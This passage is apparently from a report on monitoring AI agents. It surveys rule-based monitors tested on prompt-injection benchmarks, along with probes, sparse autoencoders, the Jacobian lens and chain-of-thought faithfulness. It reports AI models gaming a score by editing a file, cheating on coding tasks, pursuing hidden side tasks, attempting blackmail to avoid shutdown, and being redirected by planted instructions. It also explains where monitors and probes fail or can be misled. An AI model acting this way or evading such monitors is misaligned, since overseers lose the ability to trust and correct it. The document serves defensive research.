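A rule that checks only the last call would treat the two transfers alike unless it had a list of permitted accounts. An ordinary program with some memory could also tell them apart, as Kekatos and colleagues accept. But an auditor can read the whole logical version in one line, and an existing monitor can check it without new code.

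The rule still makes mistakes. It flags the first payment to any new supplier, even a legitimate one, and it allows payment of a fraudulent invoice from the furniture company if that supplier has been paid before.

### How the rules performed on recorded runs

To measure these errors, Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs from three public collections through MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal logic. The first collection, AgentDojo, tests whether instructions planted in emails and other data can redirect an agent. The second, STAC, consists of attacks in which a series of harmless-looking tool calls leads to a harmful one. The third, R-Judge, contains safe and unsafe agent records from many fields.

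They began with five general rules, which require an agent to get approval before it deletes something, switches off a protection, commits money, sends information out, or operates or reconfigures a device. They then replaced the rule on money with the payee rule in AgentDojo's banking runs. In its office runs, they replaced the rule on sending information with one that flags emails to people outside the user's contacts. The AgentDojo figures below are for runs by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the harmful runs are those in which the attack succeeded.

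| Runs | Rule | Harmful runs flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all areas | Five general rules | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| AgentDojo, banking | General rule on money | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| AgentDojo, banking | Payee rule | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| AgentDojo, office | General rule on sending | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| AgentDojo, office | Unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |
| STAC | Five general rules | 71.8% | No benign runs |
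| R-Judge | Five general rules | 23.6% | 16.3% |

The general rules catch most successful attacks in AgentDojo, but they also flag nearly a third of the benign runs. A company could hardly block that much legitimate work. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using these rules to select runs for human review instead.

A flag is also less useful if it comes late. In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7%, a rule fired only at that call, so the monitor would have had to block it immediately. In the remaining 29.9%, no rule fired.

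#### How much the payee rule helps

In banking, the payee rule removed almost half of the general rule's flags on benign runs but missed about nine more attacks in every hundred. This seems a good trade, although the benign figures come from only 25 runs, of which the general rule flagged 11 and the payee rule six. The researchers therefore also pooled 700 benign banking runs from many models. The payee rule cleared 75 of these runs, or about 11%, that the general rule had flagged. The median reduction for a single model was eight percentage points, so the 20-point fall for GPT-4o in the 25 runs is probably larger than a company should expect.

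They also report that the payee rule never flagged a benign run that the general rule had allowed. This adds little evidence, because the payee rule fires only on transfers, and the general rule already flags every transfer.

Even the better rule would produce many false alarms in an office where attacks are rare. In the earlier example, 50 of the 10,000 runs were harmful. At the banking rates, the payee rule would catch 35 of those 50 and flag about 2,390 harmless runs, so roughly one flag in 70 would be correct. The real proportion might be higher, since most of a company's invoices come from suppliers it has paid before.

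#### Harm in the content

R-Judge shows the limit of rules about actions. In many of its unsafe records, the harm lies in what the agent wrote, such as leaked private information, false statements or dangerous advice. The five rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, so a flag was only weak evidence that a record was unsafe. Better temporal logic would not fix this, because the calls may come in the same order whether the agent's advice is good or bad.

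#### Missing approvals and timestamps

All five general rules depend on approvals, but none of the 6,899 recorded GPT-4o runs in AgentDojo contained one. The condition "nobody has approved this" was always true, so the rules fired on every action of a risky type. A list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the rules would work in a company that records approvals properly.

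AgentDojo could not have recorded approvals, because its users give only one instruction, at the start. Kekatos and colleagues compared it with τ-bench, a collection of airline and retail tasks in which the user keeps talking to the agent. In 52.5% of τ-bench's 1,980 runs, the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything. However, τ-bench contains no attacks, so the researchers could not use it to measure detection.

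Searching for approvals by keyword also caused errors. The first version of their software looked for the letters "ack", as in "acknowledge", and found them in the names of tools for adding and removing Slack users. Each use of these tools counted as an approval and silenced every later rule in the run. After the researchers corrected this and a similar error, detection across AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1%. A company could easily make a similar mistake in its own `has_approval` program and might not notice, because the only symptom would be fewer alerts.

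None of the three attack collections recorded real timestamps either, so the researchers had to write their own logs to test rules about elapsed time. One such rule lets an agent export data only if it received consent within the past 24 hours. MonPoly allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one after 48 hours. This test shows that the notation can express such a rule, but not how often the rule would catch real harm.

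They propose that future logs record 12 fields for every event:

- the timestamp, the actor, the tool and the action
- the object, the recipient and the source of the data
- identifiers for the approval and the session
- the state before and after the event
- the trust domain, which marks whether the data came from a trusted system

The sample log entry for the furniture payment records the time, agent, tool and payee. It has no approval identifier, so a monitor would have to guess which approval belonged to which payment. It also does not record where the account number came from, information the payee rule needs.

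#### Trusting the history

A rule is only as sound as the history it uses. Kekatos and colleagues found that an outsider who could influence that history could defeat the payee rule in most of the runs it would otherwise flag. They then tightened the definition of a trusted source, which prevented this in their tests without changing the share of attacks or benign runs that the rule flagged.

The weak and strengthened rules produced the same results on ordinary runs, so a company that tested its rules only on such runs could not tell which version it had. It would need a test in which someone deliberately tries to mislead the monitor, and that test would cover only the methods that person tried.

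### TRAC: a model labels the events

Rules about the order of events still depend on a person or program recognising those events. In an office, many events appear in free text, such as a supplier's message that cancels an invoice. Alamdari and colleagues' method, Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance (TRAC), uses a language model to label what happened at each step, for instance "invoice received" or "invoice paid". It then uses temporal logic to determine whether the sequence of labels breaks a rule.

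TRAC does this by rewriting the rule after each step, so that it contains only what the rest of the run must satisfy. Take the rule about paying invoices, where the hollow diamond ◇ means "now or at some later step":

□ ( invoice → ◇ paid )

When an invoice arrives, TRAC adds ◇ paid to the rule as an outstanding duty. The duty stays through any unrelated steps until the agent pays, and then TRAC removes it, leaving the original rule. If the agent never pays, the duty stays and TRAC never reports a violation, as one would expect from Schneider's argument. By contrast, a rule against unapproved payments above $10,000 becomes false at the step where the agent makes one, so TRAC can then report the violation and the steps that led to it.

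Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC with language models that read a whole log and judged it directly. Small models that only labelled events for TRAC matched or outperformed much larger models acting as judges. The larger models did not reliably improve when the researchers gave them the correct labels, which suggests that they had difficulty reasoning about the order of events rather than recognising them.

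A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers gave models artificial logs and asked whether one event had followed another. Smaller models began to fail when the two events were about ten steps apart. The strongest models handled gaps of up to 1,000 steps on this simple question, but their accuracy also fell when the rule was more complex. The models tested, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer the strongest available, so newer ones may do better.

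The main comparison somewhat favours TRAC, because the researchers used TRAC itself, with perfect labels, to determine the correct answers. Any error in translating a rule into logic would count as correct. They also prove that TRAC never wrongly reports a violation if its labels are right, but a model that mislabels a reminder as a new invoice could cause a false alarm.

#### Acting before a violation

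An extended version of TRAC can also act on predictions. It generates several possible continuations of the run and estimates the chance of a violation within the next three steps. If the chance is too high, it either generates five outputs and chooses the one with the fewest predicted violations, adds a reminder of the rule to the model's input, or replaces the output with one from a model whose only instruction is to follow the rules.

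In simulated delivery, cooking and science tasks, for every model tested, at least one of these methods reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. No method was best in every case, so a company would have to test which one suited its agent. Generating several continuations at each step would also add cost and delay. The delay would probably matter less for an invoice agent than for an agent that talks to customers.

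### VIGIL: a model writes the rules

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate written instructions into formal rules, which the system then enforces. The instructions come with "skills", which are packages of guidance, scripts and tools for agents. For example, a skill for paying suppliers might include the instruction "Confirm any change of bank details by phone before you pay." The model translates this into a rule that allows a payment to account *x* only after a confirmation of the same account.

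Ordinary code then turns the agent's tool calls into a list of facts, such as each action's name, values and place in the order. A solver, a program that checks whether logical statements can all be true together, compares these facts with the rule. If the facts contradict the rule, the run breaks it, and the solver identifies the call responsible. VIGIL can also check a call before it takes effect and refuse it if it breaks the rule. The company then decides whether to halt the run, ask a person or restore an earlier state.

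Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a skill's instructions. They compared it with AgentSpec, with a language model acting as a judge, and with Progent, which turns a policy into a list of permitted tool calls:

| Method | Violations caught, out of 72 | Harmless runs flagged, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
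| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL caught far more violations than the others, but the test favored it. The researchers kept a violation only if they could identify it from the trace, which excluded cases where the evidence lay elsewhere. They also wrote the AgentSpec and Progent rules themselves and did not let those rules use memory of earlier steps, which VIGIL has. AgentSpec allows custom conditions, so a determined user could probably have caught more with it. On AgentDojo, where a single call often reveals the violation, VIGIL's F1 score was 94.2%, almost the same as the judge's 94.1%.

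VIGIL's remaining errors came from two sources. It missed violations when the relevant steps happened inside a script, because the trace recorded only that the script had run. It raised false alarms when the model translated an instruction badly. For example, one skill restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the model left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single appointment.

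The researchers also ran VIGIL on 216 runs with skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, using stand-ins for the outside programs for safety. It raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34 as real violations. In one case, a Databricks skill required the agent to stop if a piece of software was missing or out of date. The agent's check did not confirm the right version, but the agent issued commands anyway. Other violations came from the skills themselves. NVIDIA's instructions set no limit on retries after a failure, and an agent kept resubmitting expensive computing jobs.

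VIGIL took 4.4 seconds on average to check a run, including about 4.1 seconds for the translation. A company could save most of that time by translating each skill once and storing the result. It could also have someone read the stored rules before relying on them, and a careful reader would have a good chance of noticing that "bulk" was missing.

That kind of review is harder with TRAC because its model labels every step of every run. It can make a new mistake each time, and nobody could check thousands of labels in advance. But VIGIL's code works from structured tool calls and would work poorly for a rule such as "greet the customer warmly", which a labelling model could handle. Neither group tested the other's system, so their results do not show which is more accurate on the same runs.

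## Explanations drawn from a model's inputs and internal states

A rule can hold the $14,200 payment, but it doesn't show the accounts manager why the agent requested the money. Engineers have several methods for finding out without relying on the model's own words. Some measure how the output changes when an engineer changes the input, and others read the numbers the model computes while producing its output.

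### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it sounds right to the reader, without being faithful, meaning that it reports the true cause of the output. An explanation that attributes the output to the single word "today" could sound absurd and still be faithful. Asking accountants to rate explanations therefore measures only plausibility. To test faithfulness, an engineer has to change the supposed cause and see whether the output changes.

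Explanations also differ in scope. One might cover a single output, such as this payment request, while another might describe how the model handles invoices in general. Explaining one request does not explain the model's general behavior, because the model could base one request on a purchase order and the next on urgent wording. The manager needs an explanation of the request in front of her, but a developer deciding whether to release the model needs the general explanation, which is much harder to obtain.

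### Shapley values

Feature attribution divides the responsibility for one output among parts of the input, called features. A common method uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way for players in a cooperative game to share their winnings. For a model, the features take the place of the players and the output takes the place of the winnings. The share of feature *i* is

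φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of features, and the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out feature *i*, including the empty group. |*S*| is the number of features in the group, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only those features are present. The second bracket is the change in output from adding feature *i* to *S*. The first bracket weights these changes so that the result is their average over every possible order of adding the features.

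Suppose an engineer wants to compare the purchase order with the words "urgent, pay today". She runs the model with each combination and records how often it requests the payment:

| Features present | Chance of a payment request |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Purchase order only | 30% |
| "Urgent, pay today" only | 60% |
| Both | 90% |

With two features, each weight is one half:

φ(purchase order) = ½ (30 − 10) + ½ (90 − 60) = 25 points

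φ(urgent wording) = ½ (60 − 10) + ½ (90 − 30) = 55 points

The two shares add up to 80 points, the difference between having both features and having neither. The wording contributed more than twice as much as the purchase order, which should worry the manager even if this invoice is genuine.

Schneider's argument about influence implies that a monitor cannot obtain this result from a single run. The number of combinations to run doubles with each added feature, from four for two features to 1,048,576 for 20. Software usually estimates the shares from a sample of combinations, but even that is too slow for a check before every payment.

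The answer also depends on what "absent" means. The engineer could delete the words "urgent, pay today" or replace them with "pay when convenient". The model might respond differently to each change, so two correct calculations could give the wording different shares.

### Saliency maps and the 2018 sanity checks

Another kind of attribution needs less computation. It uses the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change to each part of the input would affect the output. One extra pass through the model gives a score for every pixel of an image or every word of an email. A saliency map displays these scores, usually by highlighting the highest-scoring parts.

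In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depended on the model. They replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned, so a faithful map should have changed completely. Plain gradients passed, but two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps much like the originals. Those maps mostly traced the edges of objects, so they looked convincing regardless of what the classifier had learned.

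Later researchers found that the test's result can depend on the task the classifier learned and on how the tester measures the similarity of two maps. A method that passes may still be unfaithful, and some failures may result more from the comparison than from the method. The 2018 work remains useful mainly for its approach of comparing an explanation with one from a model that has learned nothing meaningful.

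### Reading activations with a linear probe

Attribution relates a model's outputs to its inputs, while other methods examine what the model computes in between. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called activations. The list is often several thousand numbers long.

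A linear probe multiplies each activation *x* by a weight *w*, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold τ:

flag if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w_d x_d* > τ

A toy probe for "this email is a scam" might read three activations:

| Activation | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.4 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| | Sum | 2.0 |

With a threshold of 1.5, the probe flags the email. To find the weights, engineers collect scam and genuine emails, run them through the model, save the activations and fit the weights that best separate the two groups.

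The probe uses numbers the model has already computed, so running it takes almost no extra computation. But it measures only the concept its designers chose. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) also note in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a probe can recover information the model encodes but does not use. If the scam probe fires and the agent pays anyway, the manager learns something about the email but not why the agent paid.

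### Probes in Google's Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained the probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with language models that read the same prompts.

Long prompts caused the most trouble for simple probes. A standard linear probe averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt. Suppose each token of an attack request scores 4, each ordinary token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. A 20-token request on its own averages 4, so the probe flags it. If the same request sits inside 900,000 tokens of harmless code, the average falls to almost −1 and the probe misses it.

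Using the highest single-token score avoids this dilution, but a long harmless prompt is more likely to contain a high score by accident. The researchers' preferred probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. They trained it only on short prompts because training on long ones took 22 times the resources.

| Classifier | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
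|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Probe using highest tokens | 7.8% | 4.7% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
| Preferred probe, ten-token windows | 1.2% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.2% | 25.5% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.04% |

The preferred probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, close to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. The weighted error counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so it is not the share of attacks missed. On prompts designed to get past the classifiers, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%.

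Kramár and colleagues also tried sending Flash only the prompts the probe was uncertain about, which were about 8% of the total. This combination had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Google has since added misuse probes to the public version of Gemini.

The researchers tested probes on users' requests but not on the model's outputs or tool calls, so the results are weak evidence of how well a similar probe would catch an agent that misuses its access to a payment service.

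### Probes for deception

A probe for deception needs examples in which the model says something false while its activations contain the truth. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had models argue for correct and incorrect answers to factual questions, then trained linear probes to distinguish the two kinds of argument. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters (the weights set during training). Their accuracy was 70–80% on models with more than 7 billion parameters and above 90% on versions trained for reasoning.

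The researchers then removed the direction a probe had used to detect deception, looked for another that still worked, and repeated this many times. They found about 20 such directions in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in some larger models. A monitor that relies on one direction may therefore miss deception that shows up along another.

#### When the probe learns the wrong thing

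A probe can also learn the wrong thing from its training examples. If a model always answers honestly, the true answer and the answer it is about to give are the same, so a probe trained on those runs could learn to detect either one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows what can happen when the model starts to lie. It reports results in AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. AUROC is 0.5 for a useless probe and 1 for a perfect one.

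Probes trained only on runs where the model complied scored near zero at the final layer, meaning they ranked almost every pair backwards. Probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive runs scored 1.000 at the same layer, so the activations still contained the truth. A developer with only the first kind of probe might have concluded that the model had stopped representing it.

A probe trained on the invoice agent's truthful reports could learn to detect whether the agent is about to say that the invoice is paid, when its designers wanted it to detect whether the invoice is paid. The two always match in truthful reports, so the probe would work in testing on such reports but fail on the first false one.

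#### The FIBS probes

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tried to avoid such failures with more varied training data. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, each labelled by whether the model states something that it has reason to believe is false. Most transcripts contain the evidence for their label, such as a tool result that contradicts the model's answer. They also built a larger probe, a small neural network that takes input from several layers and many tokens together.

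To test the probes on agents, the researchers gave a model an ordinary task and, in some runs, secretly told it to carry out a harmful side task. After each tool call, they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score when the answer was "Yes" with its score when the answer was "No". They wrote both answers themselves, so the test did not depend on the model admitting to the side task.

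In SHADE-Arena, a collection of such tasks, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best language model that read the agent's actions. In the similar BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. The probes' leads are small, but the language models take orders of magnitude more compute to run.

The comparison has limits. The competing monitors could not read the agent's written reasoning, which might have revealed the side task. The researchers also left out some of the strongest commercial models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, because they refused too many requests. In BashArena, the researchers had to ask specifically about a hidden side task to avoid false alarms, and a company would not always know what to ask. They also counted every step after the first harmful one as harmful, so the scores do not show how often the probe would catch that first step in time to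 block it.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence that activations can reveal something the text does not. The researchers used two models deliberately trained to have different secret goals. Both models denied having a particular goal, but only one was telling the truth. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so nothing in the text showed which model was lying. The probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. As Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge, an earlier group had found probes ineffective in the same setting, so the result may depend heavily on the probe's data and design.

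Even a perfect probe of this kind would detect only statements that the model represents as false. It could detect a false report from the invoice agent that it had paid every supplier, but not a payment to a fraudster whose invoice the model represented as genuine, or true statements that misled a supplier.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs a chosen concept and labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to find the concepts by itself. It approximates a list of activations **x** as a sum of fixed patterns **d**, each with a strength *f*:

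**x** ≈ *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + *f_m***d***_m*

The network may learn many thousands of patterns, but training pushes most of their strengths to zero for any one token. Researchers label a pattern by looking at the texts where it is strongest. For the supplier's email, the output might be "payment deadlines 6.2, invoices 4.8, pressure 3.1". A monitor could raise an alert whenever a pattern labelled "fraud" exceeded some strength, although the label is an interpretation and may be wrong.

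In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether this helped with the practical task of detecting harmful intent in prompts, using activations from Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from different sources, with disguises and harmless lookalikes that the training data did not contain.

An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect at detecting harmful intent, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single pattern from the autoencoder could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 patterns did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Retraining the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost information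 about harmful intent.

The autoencoder did help the team notice that harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as closing brackets, which a probe could have used as a shortcut. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simpler methods could uncover similar problems, and that adding autoencoders to a set of ordinary detection methods brought no consistent gain. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the same researchers write that early gains repeatedly disappeared once they had found a strong alternative for comparison.

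In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used the kind of test that had revealed flaws in saliency maps. They generated artificial activations from known patterns, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those patterns. Autoencoders may still be useful for suggesting what to investigate, but a company should not treat their output as a complete list of the concepts in a model.

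### Attribution graphs

A list of active patterns doesn't show which ones affected the output. An attribution graph is a diagram of how patterns influenced each other on one input. Each node is a pattern, and each arrow is an estimate of how strongly one pattern influenced another. For the furniture invoice, the graph might show an arrow from the words "pay today" to a pattern for deadlines, and another from that pattern to the payment request.

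An investigator could use the graph to choose an experiment, such as suppressing the deadline pattern and running the model again. If the agent no longer requests the payment, the arrow was probably right. The graph alone is weaker evidence, because the autoencoder may have missed or mislabelled some patterns and the arrows are linear approximations of a nonlinear network. Gurnee and colleagues add that these graphs explain a particular output in a particular context, not what the activations would generally lead the model to say.

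### Reading words from activations

Gurnee and colleagues, who worked on Anthropic's Claude models, developed a method for that last purpose and called it the Jacobian lens. It translates activations into words from the model's own vocabulary. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations would affect the model's current and later outputs, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts. The result is one matrix per layer, *J*. To read the activations *h*, they compute

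lens(*h*) = softmax( *W* · norm( *J h* ) )

where *W* is the matrix that the model already uses to turn its last layer into scores for tokens. "Norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The highest-scoring words are those that the activations would tend to make the model say, in some context, even if it does not say them now.

They tested whether these readings were faithful by changing the underlying activations. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". They then replaced the soccer component of the activations with one for rugby, and the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps brought the new word into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

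#### What the lens found in audits

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that contained the score. As it typed the false figures, the lens showed "manipulation". In another test, a different model received fake search results, and the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", although the model's answer did not mention that the results were suspect. An operator could use a similar reading to flag a supplier's email that the agent had processed without comment.

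The researchers also examined models whose training had given them known faults, including one that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. At the start of its answers to 40 ordinary coding requests, the lens often showed words such as "fake" and "secretly", which were almost absent for a normal model. The signal did not appear on requests unrelated to coding. The researchers already knew the fault when they chose which words to count, so the experiment was easier than a search for an unknown fault.

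A further experiment used a scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model did not blackmail the executive in any of 180 runs. The researchers then removed the components for words such as "fake" and "fictional", which had suggested that the model represented the scenario as a test. After this change, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

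#### Limits of the lens

The lens can show only concepts that fit into a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It doesn't show how the words relate, so "fraud" could refer to the supplier's email or to the agent's own plan. Some readings make no sense to the researchers. Behaviour that has become automatic through training may bypass the representations that the lens detects. Those representations account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues therefore do not claim that the lens is sufficient for monitoring.

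### What can run on every action

Cost largely determines whether a method can help to stop a payment or only to investigate it afterwards:

| Method | Output | Extra work for each action | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A score for one concept | A weighted sum | Every action |
| Larger probe, as in *Telling FIBS* | A score for one concept | A small network and a short question | Every tool call |
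| Jacobian lens | A ranked list of words | One matrix multiplication per layer | Every action, if software filters the words |
| Gradient saliency map | A score for each part of the input | One backward pass through the model | Flagged actions |
| Sparse autoencoder | A list of patterns and strengths | Modest once trained, but training and labelling are expensive | Mostly investigation |
| Shapley values | A share for each feature | Many runs of the model | Investigation |
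| Attribution graph | A diagram of influences | A separate analysis for each output | Investigation |

The accounts manager could read a probe's score before she approves the payment. An attribution graph would be more useful after a fraud, when the company might have several days to explain a single transaction.

Limited access to a model can be a bigger obstacle than cost. A company that uses a model through an online service normally receives only text, so it cannot read the activations and has to rely on the developer to run a probe. It can still estimate Shapley values, because this only requires changing the inputs and observing the outputs. A company that runs an open model on its own machines can use all of these methods, provided that its software saves the activations or can recreate them from the log.

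### Can internal evidence reliably reveal deception?

The main argument for reading activations is that behaviour can never settle whether a capable model is honest, because a deceptive model could give the same answers as an honest one for as long as that served its purpose. Faking the computation behind those answers seems harder. In one small example, the FIBS experiment, two models made the same denial, but their activations provided evidence that the text could not.

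Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, rejected part of this argument, a view he had once held, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He accepts that behavioural tests are unreliable but thinks the argument's supporters do not hold internal methods to the same standard. Those methods miss some patterns and mislabel others, and nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check them against. A sufficiently capable model might also learn to compute in ways the tools cannot read.

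His most difficult objection is that researchers would have to understand nearly all of a model to show that it is not being deceptive. If a deception probe fires when the invoice agent reports that it has paid every supplier, the manager can check the bank statement. If the probe does not fire, the agent may be honest, or it may be deceiving the manager in a way that the probe's training data did not include.

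One reader replied that understanding 99.9% of a model might be enough, because developers could then run only the part they understood. Another answered that, as far as he knew, no existing explanation accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it covered. Nanda agreed that the first reader's idea might help but doubted that it was feasible. He also worried that something harmful could emerge from many pieces that each made sense on their own.

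Another reply is that developers may need to know only whether deception is common and rising from one generation of models to the next, or rare and falling. They could learn this without a complete map of any model, but they would need a measure that keeps working as models change. *The Truth Was Never Gone* shows how a probe can fail badly when a model's behaviour differs from the examples the probe was trained on.

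In 2025, there was little evidence that probes could compete with language models at monitoring agents. *Telling FIBS* now provides some, which weakens Nanda's case on that point. But he was writing mainly about systems much more capable than people, and he suggested a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability. A probe that catches 94% of lies, in models whose secret goals the researchers knew, is far from that standard.

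Nanda still recommends probes that take little compute as one layer of monitoring among several, although Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, wrote that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". Such probes can be worth adding even when they are no more accurate than a monitor that reads text, as long as they catch some cases the monitor misses.

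## Explanations in the model's own words

A company that can't read a model's activations may still be able to read what the model writes. The invoice agent might write "the invoice matches purchase order 4471 and is due on Friday" before it requests the payment. The accounts manager can understand this without training, but it may not be faithful to the process that led the agent to request the payment.

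### Reasoning before the action and accounts after it

The agent may explain a payment in reasoning written before the request, in its closing message, or in an answer to the manager the next day. Only the reasoning written beforehand can have contributed to the request, because the model reads its own earlier text as it continues. The later explanations may sound plausible without accurately describing what led to the request.

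A model may not need even the reasoning it writes before its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why by describing the transformer, the design used in nearly all leading language models. To produce each token, a transformer passes its activations through a fixed series of layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can get back to the early layers only as written text, which the model reads when it produces the next token. A sufficiently long chain of steps must therefore pass through the written reasoning.

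Suppose the furniture arrived in nine deliveries and the supplier issued two credit notes. To check whether $14,200 is the right amount, the model may have to write down running totals, and those totals are part of the calculation. If one invoice matches one purchase order, the model may not need to write anything, and any reasoning it writes may be a habit from training. Korbak and colleagues call these two cases the necessity and the propensity to think out loud.

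*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a test called MonitorBench, in which monitors did worse when a planted hint affected mainly the final answer than when an added condition shaped the steps leading to the answer.

### How written reasoning can mislead

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which written reasoning can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test:

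| What goes wrong | Payment example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification | "Urgent, pay today" produces the request, but the reasoning cites the purchase order | Add a cue that changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
| The model uses the extra computation that writing allows, but the words do not describe it | The reasoning repeats the invoice while the activations compare bank accounts | Alter the reasoning, and check whether the answer changes as expected |
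| The exact wording carries information that an ordinary reader would miss | A routine summary of the invoice also encodes a decision | Reword the text without changing its meaning, and check whether performance falls |

The first row describes a hint test. Researchers might ask a model a multiple-choice question, which it answers with B, and then ask again with a note that a professor favours C. If the model reliably answers B without the note but now answers C, the note probably caused the change. The model's reasoning is unfaithful if it argues for C without mentioning the professor.

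Early results were discouraging. As *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts, Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models could use written reasoning to justify answers that came from superficial cues. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or inserted errors into it, and found that models could still reach the correct answer. In those cases, the answer apparently did not depend on the written reasoning.

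In 2025, researchers repeated hint tests on reasoning models, which developers train to write extended reasoning before they answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes one such test, in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable models without that training. The test used only one set of exam questions and only hints about what the user believed. Korbak and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, among their evidence that written reasoning is incomplete.

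Hint tests usually involve simple questions that a model could answer without writing out any reasoning, so their results may be weak evidence about tasks where the model has to write its reasoning down.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

An operator can stop a bad payment without a complete account of the model's computation. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. An agent's reasoning might leave out half the causes of a payment and still show that the agent is about to pay an unapproved account.

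A monitor can also have the relevant information but judge it badly. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had models analyse code for security flaws. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury received the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer.

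For one model's analyses, the jury agreed with the human labels 42% of the time, whereas marking every analysis "correct" would have matched them 53% of the time. Across three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one incorrect analysis, the model claimed that certain characters in a text would make a program write past the end of its memory. The jury accepted this unanimously, although the mechanism was impossible. Two people who labelled the same analyses agreed moderately well, so the task was difficult but feasible.

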